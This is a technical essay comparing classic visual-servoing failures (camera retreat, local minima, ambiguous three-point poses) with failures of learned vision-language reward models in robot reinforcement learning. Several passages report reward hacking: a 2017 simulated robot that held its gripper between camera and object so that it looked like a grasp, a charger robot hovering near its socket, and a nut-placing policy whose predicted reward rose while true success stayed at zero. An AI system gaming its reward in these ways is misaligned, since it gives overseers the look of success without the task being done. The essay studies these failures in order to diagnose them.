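The labels can also teach a model to disregard small differences. In preparing their training data, Lee and colleagues let small errors of orientation or placement count as missing a minor requirement, and missing one minor requirement still earns a 4. That is sensible for a cup on a table, but an error of a few degrees may prevent a peg from going into its hole.

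RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark of learned policies on real robots, includes attempts in which the motion looks right but has no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. Liang, Lin and colleagues grouped these attempts with ones that broke part of the instruction, and checked how many of these failures scored at least as high as a typical complete success at the same task. Few did under Robometer, Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol, but half or more did under TOPReward and two other models. The better models therefore detect many missing effects by the end of an attempt, so not all learned rewards are insensitive in this way.

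Scores during an attempt are less dependable. RoboReward 4B's score did not change in about three quarters of the one-second steps in which the labelled progress changed. Most of the other specialised models had scores that fluctuated, which can hide a small real change just as well as a flat score can. The median model's score fell in a quarter of the steps in which the task was advancing.

*RARM* (2026) compared the total reward that different models gave to a failed and a successful attempt. The failure earned 97% as much as the success under GVL, 88% under Robometer, 84% under Robo-Dopamine and 50% under RARM's own model. An algorithm that maximised GVL's total would gain almost nothing by succeeding. However, the paper converted every model's output into accumulated reward, and not all of the models are meant to work that way.

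None of these studies moved one object by known amounts in a simulator, say a millimetre or a degree at a time, and recorded the score for each image. Those measurements would be the closest counterpart to an interaction matrix.

### Pass-or-fail and progress rewards

A reward can be flat even when it comes from the true state of the scene. A simulator that measures how far an object has moved towards its goal gives no credit while the gripper is still on its way to the object. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) points out that this measure stays the same whether the robot is approaching purposefully or hesitating. One remedy the paper considers is

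r = 0.8p + 0.2c, with c = 1 − tanh(5d)

where p is the object's progress from 0 to 1 and d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the object. At 10 cm, c is about 0.54, and at 1 cm it is about 0.95, so the approach now earns something. At half a metre, c is only about 0.01 and nearly flat again.

A pass-or-fail reward is flatter still, because it gives every failure the same score. In the simulations that led them to choose five levels, Lee and colleagues compared it with progress rewards on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation problems. They labelled videos of attempts in three ways, all from the simulator's own reward:

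- 1 for success and 0 for failure
- progress on a continuous scale from 0 to 1
- the same progress sorted into five levels

They then trained a VLM to predict each kind of label and used its predictions to improve a policy already trained on demonstrations, scoring each attempt once, at the end. The policy improved almost as quickly with either progress reward as with the simulator's true pass-or-fail reward, but did much worse with the learned pass-or-fail reward. Scoring progress in five levels worked about as well as using a continuous scale.

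The model's mistakes explain the poor training better than flat rewards do, since the true pass-or-fail reward was just as flat and did best. A wrong verdict turns 0 into 1, whereas a mistake about progress may be off by only one level. Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on new attempts and the performance of the policy trained with it.

The true pass-or-fail reward probably worked because the policy already succeeded some of the time, so training had successes to reinforce. The experiment provides little evidence about rewards given at every moment, and RoboReward's five levels are too coarse for that purpose.

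### Where the comparison breaks down

A servo near a singularity and a robot learning from a flat reward both lack information about some direction, but the servo makes violent movements, while the learner gets no guidance and drifts.

The difference comes from how each method handles a weak response. The pseudo-inverse divides by it, so the less the image changes with a motion, the larger the motion the controller commands. Reinforcement learning generally makes an action more likely in proportion to how much the reward improves, so a tiny improvement leads to a tiny adjustment.

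Some servo controllers behave like the learner in this respect. Colotti, García Fontán and colleagues (2024), in *Determination of All Stable and Unstable Equilibria for Image-Point-Based Visual Servoing*, analyse one that replaces the pseudo-inverse with the transpose of L, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped:

v = −λLᵀe

This controller moves in the direction that reduces the squared image error fastest. It multiplies by the response instead of dividing by it, so near a singularity it moves slowly along the affected direction. Colotti and colleagues prove that it comes to rest at the same poses as the pseudo-inverse controller. A singularity therefore causes violent motion only when the controller inverts the response.

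A learner also differs from both controllers in that it tries random variations. If their scores differ by less than the error in the scores, chance largely determines which variations training reinforces. Many training programs also rescale these differences to a standard size before each update, which enlarges the errors along with any real signal. In that case, the learner somewhat resembles a servo amplifying noise near a singularity.

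A policy can also settle where the reward levels off. In *RDA* (2026), an AI agent that designs rewards diagnoses a robot's failure to plug in a charger. The robot grasped the charger, carried it to the socket and held it there, nearly aligned, until time ran out. The reward was a formula rather than a learned visual score, with separate terms for stages such as lifting and aligning and a bonus of 10 for completing the insertion. The agent thought it likely that the terms for getting close had already reached their maximum near the socket and that nothing rewarded the first contact. The robot earned a high reward by hovering and never got far enough to receive the bonus.

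## Wrong states that look right to the camera

A servo controller that uses only three points as features can reduce its image error to exactly zero and still leave the camera in the wrong place. According to Chaumette and colleagues, the error is zero at four distinct camera poses, which are impossible to tell apart. In a local minimum, by contrast, the controller stalls with some error remaining.

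### Three points, four camera poses

Let a, b and c be the distances from the camera's lens to three points A, B and C. The image shows the direction of each point, which gives the angle between any two lines of sight. If we also know the sides of the triangle ABC, the law of cosines relates the distances:

a² + b² − 2ab cos γ = AB²
a² + c² − 2ac cos β = AC²
b² + c² − 2bc cos α = BC²

Here γ is the angle between the lines of sight to A and B, β the angle for A and C, and α the angle for B and C. The three equations have three unknowns, but because the unknowns are squared, the system can have more than one solution. *P3P Made Easy* (Lee, Vandewalle and Civera, 2025) reduces the system to a single fourth-degree equation, which has at most four real solutions. Johann August Grunert derived an equivalent equation in 1841.

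A symmetrical example has all four. Put an equilateral triangle with sides of about 34.6 cm (the square root of 1,200) on a table, and hold the camera over its centre, 40 cm from each corner. The cosine of each angle is then 5/8. To see whether another distance to A fits the same image, keep B and C at 40 cm. Both equations that contain a become

a² − 50a + 400 = 0, or (a − 10)(a − 40) = 0

So A can also be 10 cm from the lens. In that second pose, the camera is about 36 cm from its first position, less than 9 cm above the table and just outside corner A, yet all three points appear in the same places in the image. The near corner can also be B or C, so there are four possible poses in total.

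The camera moves from the first pose to the second by swinging 60 degrees around the line through B and C. B and C stay fixed relative to the camera during the swing. A leaves its original line of sight, then crosses it again closer to the lens. At some camera positions the two crossings merge, and A moves along its line of sight for an instant. These positions lie on the danger cylinder, where a small swing barely changes the image.

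Four poses is the maximum, and most images have fewer. Lee, Vandewalle and Civera ran their method on 100 million random three-point problems and found 168,853,586 distinct poses, or about 1.7 per problem.

If a controller starts near one of the wrong poses, it can settle there with zero error. Estimating the pose first still leaves several candidates, and the software needs other information to choose between them. The usual remedy is to add a fourth point. If four points lie in one plane and no three are in line, only one pose fits, so the square from the first section avoids this problem. The software must still identify each corner, because a plain square looks the same after a quarter turn.

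### Depth along a line of sight

A single image point leaves a whole line of possible positions, whereas three points leave a few separate poses. Since x = X/Z and y = Y/Z, the points (X, Y, Z) and (kX, kY, kZ) have the same image for any positive k, so a pixel gives a point's direction but not its distance. The same problem occurs with whole objects. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a 2 cm cube 50 cm away and a 4 cm cube 1 m away are both 32 pixels wide.

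Knowing the cube's size resolves this in principle, because its width in pixels then gives its distance. But the width changes very little with distance. Moving the 2 cm cube 1 cm further away makes it about 0.6 pixels narrower in the image, while moving it 1 cm sideways shifts it by 16 pixels.

Ordinary pictures contain other depth cues, such as shadows and the place where an object meets the table. If the software has the table's position, it can use that contact point to calculate where the object is. Lifting the object removes this cue, so a toy in mid-air can cover the same part of the image as a toy lying on the table further back.

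A second camera lets you recover the missing distance, because the lines of sight from the two cameras cross at the object. If the second camera views the object from the side at the same range, the 1 cm change in depth shifts the object by 16 pixels in its image. This is why two cameras were enough for the pin and hole in Hespanha and colleagues' example.

### The gripper between the camera and the object

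In 2017 a simulated robot learned to exploit this ambiguity while OpenAI and DeepMind were training policies from human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method. The system selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot's behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them. A reward network learns to predict these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the network's scores. These steps run in parallel, so people keep judging recent behaviour.

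OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot trained to grasp an object instead held its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

People judged the clips, and the reward was a network trained on their choices. On a flat screen, a gripper in front of an object overlaps it much as a gripper around the object does. If people prefer clips with this overlap to clear misses, the network learns to score overlap highly, and training on that reward makes overlap more common, whether or not the gripper touches the object.

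To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to estimate. The post gives no success rates from before or after the change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to the judges' single viewpoint. That explanation is correct but incomplete, since the fix kept the single viewpoint and added depth information to the picture.

More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward fitted only to early behaviour could produce bizarre results, such as a policy for the video game Pong that avoided losing points but never scored. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training. In the gripper case, people did keep giving feedback, but they made the same mistake in their new judgements.

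Perfect labels would not be enough either if the images were identical. Suppose 100 training images look the same, and a simulator labels 90 of them as real grasps and 10 as a gripper in front of the object. A network that minimises squared error will score all of them 0.9, the best possible prediction for that data. If the policy then learns to hold the gripper in front of the object every time, the score stays at 0.9 while the success rate drops to zero.

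### Robot videos that a vision-language model misjudged

Lee and colleagues describe three scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 that at first look like the same problem. The model gave full marks for a closed drawer and for a toy monkey that never clearly reached its towel, and 2 out of 5 for an opened drawer.

Depth doesn't explain the model's error about the closed drawer, because the gripper ended up to the right of the handle, and a camera registers sideways errors well. The final state, which is all the scoring rubric depends on, was also visible. The model's description of the video included a grasp and a pull that never happened, but it correctly listed the wooden box, its black handle, some metal bowls and a can of green beans. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model filled in a typical manipulation story from partial evidence.

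That explanation fits the opened drawer less well, because a typical story would have ended with the drawer open. The model missed what happened at the end of the video, and its description stopped with the gripper in front of the handle, apparently ready to grasp it.

The monkey is the only case where depth could explain the error. Lee and colleagues call the toy "obviously hovering" in a caption but describe the final frame as ambiguous in the discussion. Either way, 5 out of 5 was the wrong score. The model either missed that the toy was visibly in the air or scored an unclear picture as if it were certain that the robot had put the toy down.

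Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on these two tasks, with rewards from three sources, and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

| Source of reward | Monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Both models did worse on the monkey task than on the drawer task, which may be because height above the towel is hard to judge. Or the monkey task itself may be harder, since the human reward also produced a lower success rate on it. With 20 trials per success rate, the results can't separate these explanations. But RoboReward 8B judged both tasks well enough to be useful, so at least some of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's errors were avoidable.

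Similar errors occur in other reward models. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reviewed robot attempts and found two relevant kinds of error in every model it examined. The models were uncertain about an object's state when the view was incomplete, and they gave moderate progress scores to attempts that were close to the goal or aligned with it but did not complete the task.

### Different images, nearly the same representation

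A model can also confuse two states when their images differ. The first stage of a VLM is an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers. If φ is the encoder and g is everything after it, the score is

J(y) = g(φ(y))

If φ gives the same numbers for two images, they get the same score for any g, just as two states do when the camera produces the same image for both. If the numbers are nearly the same, g can separate the images only by responding strongly to a small difference.

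Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) documented such weaknesses using pairs of images that differ in little except a spatial relation, so that they could test that relation on its own. Tong and colleagues (2024) collected "CLIP-blind pairs", which are visibly different images that CLIP maps to nearly the same embedding. CLIP-type rewards depend on the image only through its embedding, so they give both images in such a pair nearly the same score.

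VLMs that generate text often fail to use visual information that their encoders capture. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models could judge how steeply a surface slants from its texture, and they failed. But a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the encoder's output, recovered the physical slant with an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites 2025 work in which readouts from the encoder also outperformed the complete VLM on visual tasks.

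Some of the loss may occur in the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well the model's image data could be used to separate the objects in a picture. Performance rose through the first two thirds of the layers, then fell steeply.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models miss visual differences because they convert images into words and then compare the words. They do much better with things that have names, even when their internal representations contain enough detail about things that don't. If that is right, it is a problem for reward models, because many important states have no name of their own. A gripper around a handle and a gripper 2 cm in front of it may both be described as "gripper at the handle".

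### Judging depth from the picture plane

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) measures how far a model's judgements about a three-dimensional scene follow the flat image. It uses rendered scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. In one scene, the question is whether a pink cube would fit between two other objects. The cube looks too big in the image, where it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60, because it is closer to the camera. In the scene itself, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it would fit easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't fit. All three answered correctly when given a map of the scene from above.

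The full test covers five relations: closer, taller, touching, between and fits. For each relation, Dan chose a shortcut based on the picture, such as comparing widths in pixels, and built the questions so that the shortcut is right exactly half the time. On medium-difficulty questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the shortcut was right and 61% when it was wrong, so its shortcut gap, the first score minus the second, was 35 points.

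Dan then gave the models the same scenes in other forms. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for the medium questions about whether an object fits.

| Model | Picture only | Picture, pixel measurements and depths | Floor coordinates and exact definitions, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 10 | −2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 45 | 20 | 0 |

When given coordinates and definitions, the models answered 99 to 100% of the questions correctly. They can therefore reason about these relations, and most of their difficulty is in working out the layout from the picture.

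When Dan asked the models to draw the layout from above, they mostly ordered the objects correctly by depth but compressed the depth distances. On medium scenes, GPT-5.5's maps kept about 0.61 of the true ratio of depth to width, the same as copying positions from the picture, while Opus 5.5's kept 0.83. If the same compression applies to robot scenes, GPT-5.5 would place a gripper that is really 10 cm in front of a cup only about 6 cm from it, relative to sideways distances, which would favour the false grasp of 2017.

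The test is limited as evidence about rewards because its scenes are static and its main results come from models at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 33% to 57% on questions about fitting where the picture misleads. Touching is the relation most like grasping, but every touching question with a misleading picture also involved an object that blocked part of the view, so those results can't isolate the effect of depth. The effect does extend to photographs. When the object lower in the frame was farther away than the other, the three models' gaps were 10 to 22 points.

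Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, kept simulated rooms fixed and moved the camera instead. They asked models which of two similar objects, such as two chairs, was actually larger, using viewpoints that made the apparent sizes misleading. GPT-5.4's answers matched the apparent sizes in 61% of cases and were correct in 16%. Across eight models, the share of answers that matched the apparent sizes ranged from 36% to 68%.

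They also photographed 35 pairs of real objects from different viewpoints. GPT-5 mini gave contradictory answers on 30 of the pairs, each time choosing the object that looked larger. The same model checked RoboReward's manufactured labels. That work did not mainly involve comparing sizes, but the result is a reason to have people check labels that depend on distance.

Models make similar errors about direction. In examples from *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), they used left and right as seen in the image to answer questions about a room's layout.

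The two studies seem to disagree about what spatial information the models hold internally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could easily read the apparent size relation from the internal representations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but could read the true size relation only slightly better than chance. Dan examined two newer Qwen models and could read each object's position on the floor about as well as from exact pixel measurements. Yet when these models drew maps, the depth-to-width ratio was only about a quarter to a third of the true value.

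The tests differ in difficulty as well as in the model used. On a flat floor, an object's position in the image largely determines its position on the floor, so Dan's probe could learn to convert one to the other. The probe's success shows that the necessary image measurements reach the language model, but it doesn't show that the model has worked out the layout. Real size is harder to recover because it requires combining apparent size with distance.

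Further training that leaves the encoder unchanged, as RoboReward's did, can't restore a difference that the encoder has removed.

### Missing evidence and missed evidence

The remedy depends on whether the image lacks the evidence or the model fails to use it. A practical check is to give the same footage to a careful person, or the exact image measurements to a program. Dan's program answered 65% of the medium questions about fitting correctly from pixel measurements alone, and 97% when it also had camera depths. A model that still gets them wrong when given both is not using evidence it has.

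When the image lacks the evidence, a larger model can only guess better. The designer has to change what the robot records, by adding a camera, moving the existing one, putting reference marks in the scene or measuring contact directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared two remedies for misleading views. A better viewpoint raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 51%. A depth map of the original view raised it only to 33% and made answers that followed appearance more common. Some of their images did contain the evidence, so the better viewpoint may have helped partly by making hard questions easier.

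A model can also decline to answer, but current models do this unreliably. When less than 5% of an object was visible, GPT-5 mini chose "cannot determine" for only 8% of the questions that required seeing the object. GPT-5.4 picked the most informative of five views 71% of the time, but its success rate fell to 29% when it first had to either answer correctly or recognise that it needed another view.

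After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost stopped following apparent size, but it declined to answer in 86% of the misleading cases and was right in the other 14%. For a robot, declining is still better than rewarding a failure if the reward has a value for "don't know". A scale from 1 to 5 has no such value, so an ambiguous video has to get one of the five scores.

Extra cameras may change little when the model fails to use evidence it already has. In *World Action Agent* (2026), a system in which a VLM directs a robot, the model judged that both gripper fingers overlapped the sides of a box of pudding, even though an available side view showed that the box was offset from them. The gripper closed on nothing, and repeated attempts like this used up the time for the task. Combining viewpoints is a known weakness. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) cites All-Angles Bench, which found models weak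 at matching objects across views and at judging relative distance and camera pose.

*RMTL* (2026) scores each moment from six fixed cameras and uses the average as the reward, because the scores for the same moment can differ substantially between cameras. Averaging smooths out random errors, but it can also hide a failure that only one camera shows. If five views appear to show a grasp and each receives 0.9, while the sixth shows the gap between the gripper and the object and receives 0.1, the average is still about 0.77.

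## Falling image error on a path that misses the goal

A controller can fail even when only the right pose gives zero image error. The camera may back away from the target while the error falls, or the error may stop falling before it reaches zero.

### Camera retreat

Suppose a camera faces a square at the right distance, with the square in the centre of the image but turned by an angle θ. The camera only has to roll by θ about its optical axis. During a pure roll, each corner would follow a circular arc around the centre of the image.

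The standard IBVS control law is instead designed to shrink all eight components of the error at the same rate, which moves each corner towards its target in a straight line. A straight line between two points on a circle runs inside the circle, so all four corners get closer to the centre and the square shrinks in the image. To make the square look smaller, the camera has to move back, which engineers call camera retreat.

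The size of the retreat follows from the geometry. A corner at distance R from the optical axis and depth Z appears at a distance R/Z from the centre of the image. Halfway along the straight path, this distance has shrunk by a factor of cos(θ/2). Since R is fixed, the depth must have grown to

Z_mid = Z_start / cos(θ/2)

At the midpoint, the camera is 1.41 times as far away as at the start for a 90° turn, and 5.8 times as far for a 160° turn. For 180°, the straight paths run through the centre of the image, the cosine is zero, and the camera retreats without limit.

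The image error falls even while the camera backs away, so it doesn't reveal the retreat. In a 160° turn, when a quarter of the error is gone, the camera has rolled only about 9° and has almost doubled its distance from the target. When half is gone, it has rolled 80° and is at its furthest point. It then moves back in as it completes the roll. In theory it reaches the goal after any turn of less than 180°, but a real robot arm may not be able to move back far enough.

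Gans and colleagues simulated these turns with the camera 1.4 m from a square. The image error reached zero for turns of up to about 160°. At about 165°, the camera retreated more than 10 m, and the simulation stopped. According to the formula, the retreat reaches 10 m at 166°. A controller that first estimated the pose kept the camera almost in place during the same turns, so the difficulty comes from the choice of error rather than from the task. Gans and colleagues credit Chaumette's *Potential problems of stability and convergence in image-based and position-based visual servoing* (1997) with first noting the problem.

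Marey and Chaumette (2008), in *Analysis of Classical and New Visual Servoing Control Laws*, calculated the camera's first movement. For a 90° turn, the camera starts to back away from the square at a speed of λZ, where Z is its current distance from the square and λ is the constant in the control law. It backs away even if it starts too far from the square and should be moving closer, and the further away it is, the faster it moves.

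For a 180° turn, the calculated velocity contains no rotation. Each corner's straight path to its target passes through the centre of the image, and a roll moves the corner at right angles to that path, so rolling brings no corner closer to its target. The camera only moves back, so the corners converge on the centre and the error falls towards half its initial value without reaching it.

These results assume that the controller recomputes the interaction matrix as the camera moves. A common alternative is to use the matrix for the goal pose throughout, which makes the unwanted motion forwards instead. Marey and Chaumette tried both versions on a real robot arm that had to roll its camera by 170° and move it half a metre closer to a square. The camera moved forwards with the fixed matrix until the square's corners left its view, and backwards with the recomputed matrix until the arm reached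 its joint limits. Engineers have since found several remedies, such as controlling the roll separately.

### Errors that no camera motion can reduce

A local minimum can arise when a camera that can only slide sideways sees two points, one 10 pixels too far left and the other 10 pixels too far right. Sliding in either direction moves one point closer to its target and the other farther away by the same amount, so the controller computes a velocity of zero even though both points are in the wrong place.

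A camera that moves freely has the same problem with four points. They supply eight numbers, but the camera has only six independent motions, so it can't change the numbers in every combination. The control law v = −λL⁺e gives zero velocity for any error e in the null space of L⁺, where L⁺e = 0. With four points, this null space always has at least two dimensions, so the controller doesn't respond to some patterns of error. The camera gets stuck only if a real pose produces such a pattern and the controller leads the camera there.

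Three points give six image coordinates, so away from singular configurations the null space contains only the zero vector. Adding a fourth point can remove the false poses with zero error, but it also makes stalls possible.

Chaumette and colleagues simulated a stall with four points. Every component of the error fell smoothly and at the same rate, and the points moved in straight lines. But the error levelled off slightly above zero, and the camera stopped far from the goal. An engineer watching the curves would have seen no sign of the problem until the last few steps, when a small error remained.

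Marey and Chaumette tried to design a controller that would reach the goal from any start. They combined the eight errors into six:

e₆ = L*⁺(s − s*)

Here L* is the interaction matrix at the goal. As long as the matrices keep full rank, the controller can make all six combined errors fall to zero from any starting pose. But the combined errors can be zero when the original eight are not. In one simulation, the camera was supposed to stop 50 cm in front of a square but ended up seeing it edge-on, with the four corners in a line and a combined error of zero. Three standard controllers reached the goal from the same start.

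In a second simulation, the square looked tilted from the goal pose. The new controller and two of the three standard ones stopped in a local minimum, while the third drove the camera into the plane of the square. The proof of convergence was correct, but it applied to the combined error, not to the camera's pose.

### All the resting poses for four points

Researchers used to find local minima by trying starting poses in simulation, which can't show how many other minima exist. Colotti and colleagues computed every pose at which the controller stops, for selected four-point tasks. They described each pose by the image coordinates and depths of the points, and wrote equations requiring the controller's velocity to be zero and the distances between the points to match the real object. A computer algebra program then found all the solutions, which took up to 35 hours per task.

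The researchers also checked what would happen if the camera moved slightly away from each of these poses. The camera returns to a pose that is a minimum, but if the pose is a saddle, it returns after some displacements and moves further away after others.

| Arrangement of the four points | Goal pose | False minima | Saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in one plane | Facing one side of the object | 1 | 2 |
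| Not in one plane | Arbitrary | 1 | 2 |
| Irregular, in one plane | Tilted relative to the image | 1 | 2 |
| Irregular, in one plane | Parallel to the image | 0 | 1 |
| Rectangle (three shapes tested) | Centred, parallel to the image | 0 | 1 |
| Square | Centred, parallel to the image | 0 | 0 |

Saddles matter because they lie on the boundary between starting poses that lead to the goal and those that lead to the false minimum. Colotti and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from within 1 cm and 0.5° of each saddle. In the three tasks with a false minimum, between 49% and 52% of the runs reached the goal, and the rest reached the false minimum. In the task with irregular points parallel to the image, which has a saddle but no false minimum, every run reached the goal.

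The even split applies only to starts close to the boundary, so it isn't a general failure rate. There, a difference in starting pose too small to control can decide the outcome. When the researchers repeatedly started a physical robot from the same nominal pose near a saddle, it sometimes went to the goal and sometimes to the false minimum.

Measurement noise doesn't get the camera out of the false minimum either. In further simulations, the researchers added errors of up to 5 pixels and started the camera up to 1 m and 15° from a saddle. Every run ended close to the goal or close to the false minimum and stayed there. Noise mattered mainly at the boundary between these two outcomes, where it made the result random.

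The mistake may not be obvious from the final image. In two of the three tasks with a false minimum, the points were in nearly the same places in the image as at the goal, though in the third they were in very different places.

The centred square has no false minimum and no saddle, but the controller still doesn't reach the goal from every starting pose. If the camera needs a 180° turn to reach the goal, it retreats forever instead. The image error stays finite however far away the camera is, so it can keep falling without the camera ever settling.

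Rectangles show what happens as the shape approaches a square. The saddle is on the other side of the rectangle, with the camera looking back at it, at a distance of

Z = Z_goal (1 + k²) / |1 − k²|

where k is the ratio of the sides. If the goal is 30 cm away, the saddle is 92.5 cm away for k = 5/7 and about 21 m away for k = 69/70. For a square, it disappears to infinity.

The results so far are for controllers that use the exact, current interaction matrix, which ensures that the image error never rises. Colotti and colleagues also analysed controllers that use the fixed matrix for the goal pose. These had no false minimum in any of the tasks tested, including the two with points not in one plane, where controllers using the current matrix could get trapped. With the fixed matrix, however, the image error can rise, the points follow erratic paths, and some runs failed because the camera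 came too close to the object.

### From points to whole images

Photometric servoing compares whole images instead of corners. Its error is the pixel-by-pixel difference in brightness between the current image and the goal image. This makes it more like learned rewards, which also depend on the appearance of the whole scene.

The error now depends on how patterns overlap, so it guides the camera only when the camera is already close to its goal. If a dark square 20 pixels wide on a plain white background is 30 pixels to one side of its goal position, it doesn't overlap the square in the goal image, and moving it one pixel doesn't change the total error. Once it is less than 20 pixels away, each pixel of sideways movement towards the goal reduces the number of mismatched pixels by 40.

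Repeated patterns create false minima in the image error. If a wall has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 10 pixels gives an almost perfect match. A controller that starts 8 pixels from the correct position will follow the falling error 2 pixels the wrong way and stop.

Another approach uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to summarise the whole image in a few numbers. According to Chaumette and colleagues, engineers can estimate the interaction matrix for these numbers by moving the camera and recording how they change. However, no theoretical analysis of stability is possible.

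A VLM's score is even harder to analyse. Colotti and colleagues relied on exact polynomial equations, and with the current interaction matrix, even five points were too many for their solver. Nobody can list all the states where a policy trained on a VLM's score might come to rest, so researchers have to train policies and see where they end up.

### A nut that never reached the peg

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) includes such an experiment. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg (the Assemble-Nut task). The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model without special training. At every step, the model received the instruction and a few frames of the attempt so far, and output 1 if the task was complete or 0 if it wasn't.

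The policy trained on these answers alone. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the true success rate stayed at zero. Anyone who followed only the predicted reward would have concluded that the robot was learning the task.

The researchers found that VLMs often classify pick-and-place tasks as successful too early, for example when the robot has only picked up the object. The models can also fail to recognize success when the task is later completed. To measure both errors, the researchers cut three successful demonstrations of each task after every step. This produced many clips per demonstration, most of which ended before the task was complete. The table shows how often the model gave a reward of 1.

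| Task | Clips that ended too early | Clips that ended in success |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| PickPlace-Can (move a can to its place) | 26.1% | 100% |
| NutAssembly-Square (fit a square nut onto a peg) | 1.4% | 33.3% |
| Stick-Pull (pull a box with a stick) | 0% | 0% |

The first row explains much of the failed training. In Assemble-Nut, the model was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one. Even a low false positive rate, here 5.3%, can mislead a policy because it is an average over all the unfinished clips. If the errors cluster around one moment, such as the pick-up, the policy can learn to stay at that point and collect a reward at every step.

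On PickPlace-Can, by contrast, the model recognised every real success but also rewarded a quarter of the unfinished clips. In a separate experiment with one reward at the end of each attempt, a policy trained with this model did poorly on the task. False positives are a more likely cause than missed successes, since the model missed no successes in the demonstrations. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to eliminate false positives, training improved, even though the model then missed 31% of the real successes.

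In Stick-Pull, the model rejected everything, so its reward was flat and contained no information about the task.

These percentages come from three expert demonstrations per task. A policy in training gets into situations that an expert never does, so the true error rates during training may have been quite different.

### Telling a stuck policy from a false goal

A policy that stops at an intermediate state may be stuck, or it may have found the behaviour that earns the most reward. If it is stuck, completing the task would earn more, but training hasn't produced a policy that does so. If the intermediate state is a false goal, completing the task would earn less, so better training only makes the robot more reliable at the wrong behaviour.

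Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the model gives 1 point for every step in which the robot holds the nut in the air. A robot that picks up the nut at step 30 and keeps holding it earns 70 points. Another robot picks it up at step 30, puts it on the peg at step 60 and lets go. Its total depends on how the model scores the finished task:

- With 0 points per step for a nut on the peg, it earns 30, so holding the nut is the better strategy.
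- With 1 point per step, it also earns 70, so nothing in the reward favours finishing.
- With 2 points per step, it earns 110, and a robot that goes on holding the nut is stuck.

The practical test is to score a successful attempt and the stalled policy's attempt the same way, over the same number of steps, and compare the totals. A success rate of zero doesn't show whether a policy was stuck, had a false goal or received too little useful reward to learn from. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, policies trained with RoboReward or RoboCLIP also failed to solve any of four simulated tasks, which included Assemble-Nut and Stick-Pull. Without the comparison, it is unclear which of these explanations applies.

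For the original Assemble-Nut experiment, the evidence suggests a false goal. The model hardly ever rewarded the finished task, so a policy that completed it would have gained little. A weak training method is a less likely explanation, because the robot started with a policy that imitated successful demonstrations, and the same method peaked at roughly 60 to 80% success with the true reward in the paper's main experiments. Those experiments gave one reward per attempt rather than one per step, so the comparison isn't exact.

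The Assemble-Nut reward misidentified the goal itself, so it is closer to the wrong poses with zero error in the previous section than to either servoing failure in this one. In a local minimum, the goal still has the lowest error, but the controller can't reach it. In camera retreat, the controller has the right goal but takes a bad path. The Assemble-Nut failure was worse than a wrong pose with zero error in one respect, because a wrong pose can at best tie with the right one, while the unfinished nut task apparently scored higher than the finished one.

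A local minimum is a better match for a policy that is stuck even though a higher reward is possible. The charger robot from *RDA*, which hovered near the socket, may be an example. It was stuck if hovering for the rest of the attempt gave less reward than insertion would have. If hovering gave more, it was the better strategy under that reward, and the designer would have to change the reward before further training could help.

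## Features that leave the view

Pose-based visual servoing (PBVS) avoids camera retreat because its error is the camera's pose. But that error doesn't depend on where the target appears in the image, so the camera can follow a good path through space and still lose sight of the target.

### A point that crosses the border

In one common form of PBVS, the error consists of t, the camera's position relative to its goal, and θu, the rotation between the two poses, with angle θ and axis u. Chaumette and colleagues give the control law as

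v = −λRᵀt, ω = −λθu

Here v is only the translational part of the velocity, ω is the rotational part, and R converts t into the camera's axes. If the pose estimate is perfect, the camera moves in a straight line and turns about a single axis. Neither formula contains an image coordinate.

Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, so the side borders are 320 pixels from the centre and the top and bottom borders are 240 pixels from it. The focal length is 800 pixels. A flat target faces the camera from 80 cm away, and one of its corners is 30 cm to the right of the optical axis. That corner appears 800 × 30/80 = 300 pixels to the right of the centre. The camera only has to roll by 160°, and PBVS commands exactly that. After a roll of θ, the corner's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre are

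300 cos θ and 300 sin θ

The vertical distance reaches 240 pixels at 53°, and the corner leaves the image. The rotation error has by then fallen by a third, as the designer intended. The corner would come back into view at 127°, and its goal position is well inside the image. But if the target is a rectangle centred in the image, the opposite corner leaves through the opposite border at the same moment. The two remaining corners are too few to compute a pose, so the controller can no longer calculate the error it is meant to reduce.

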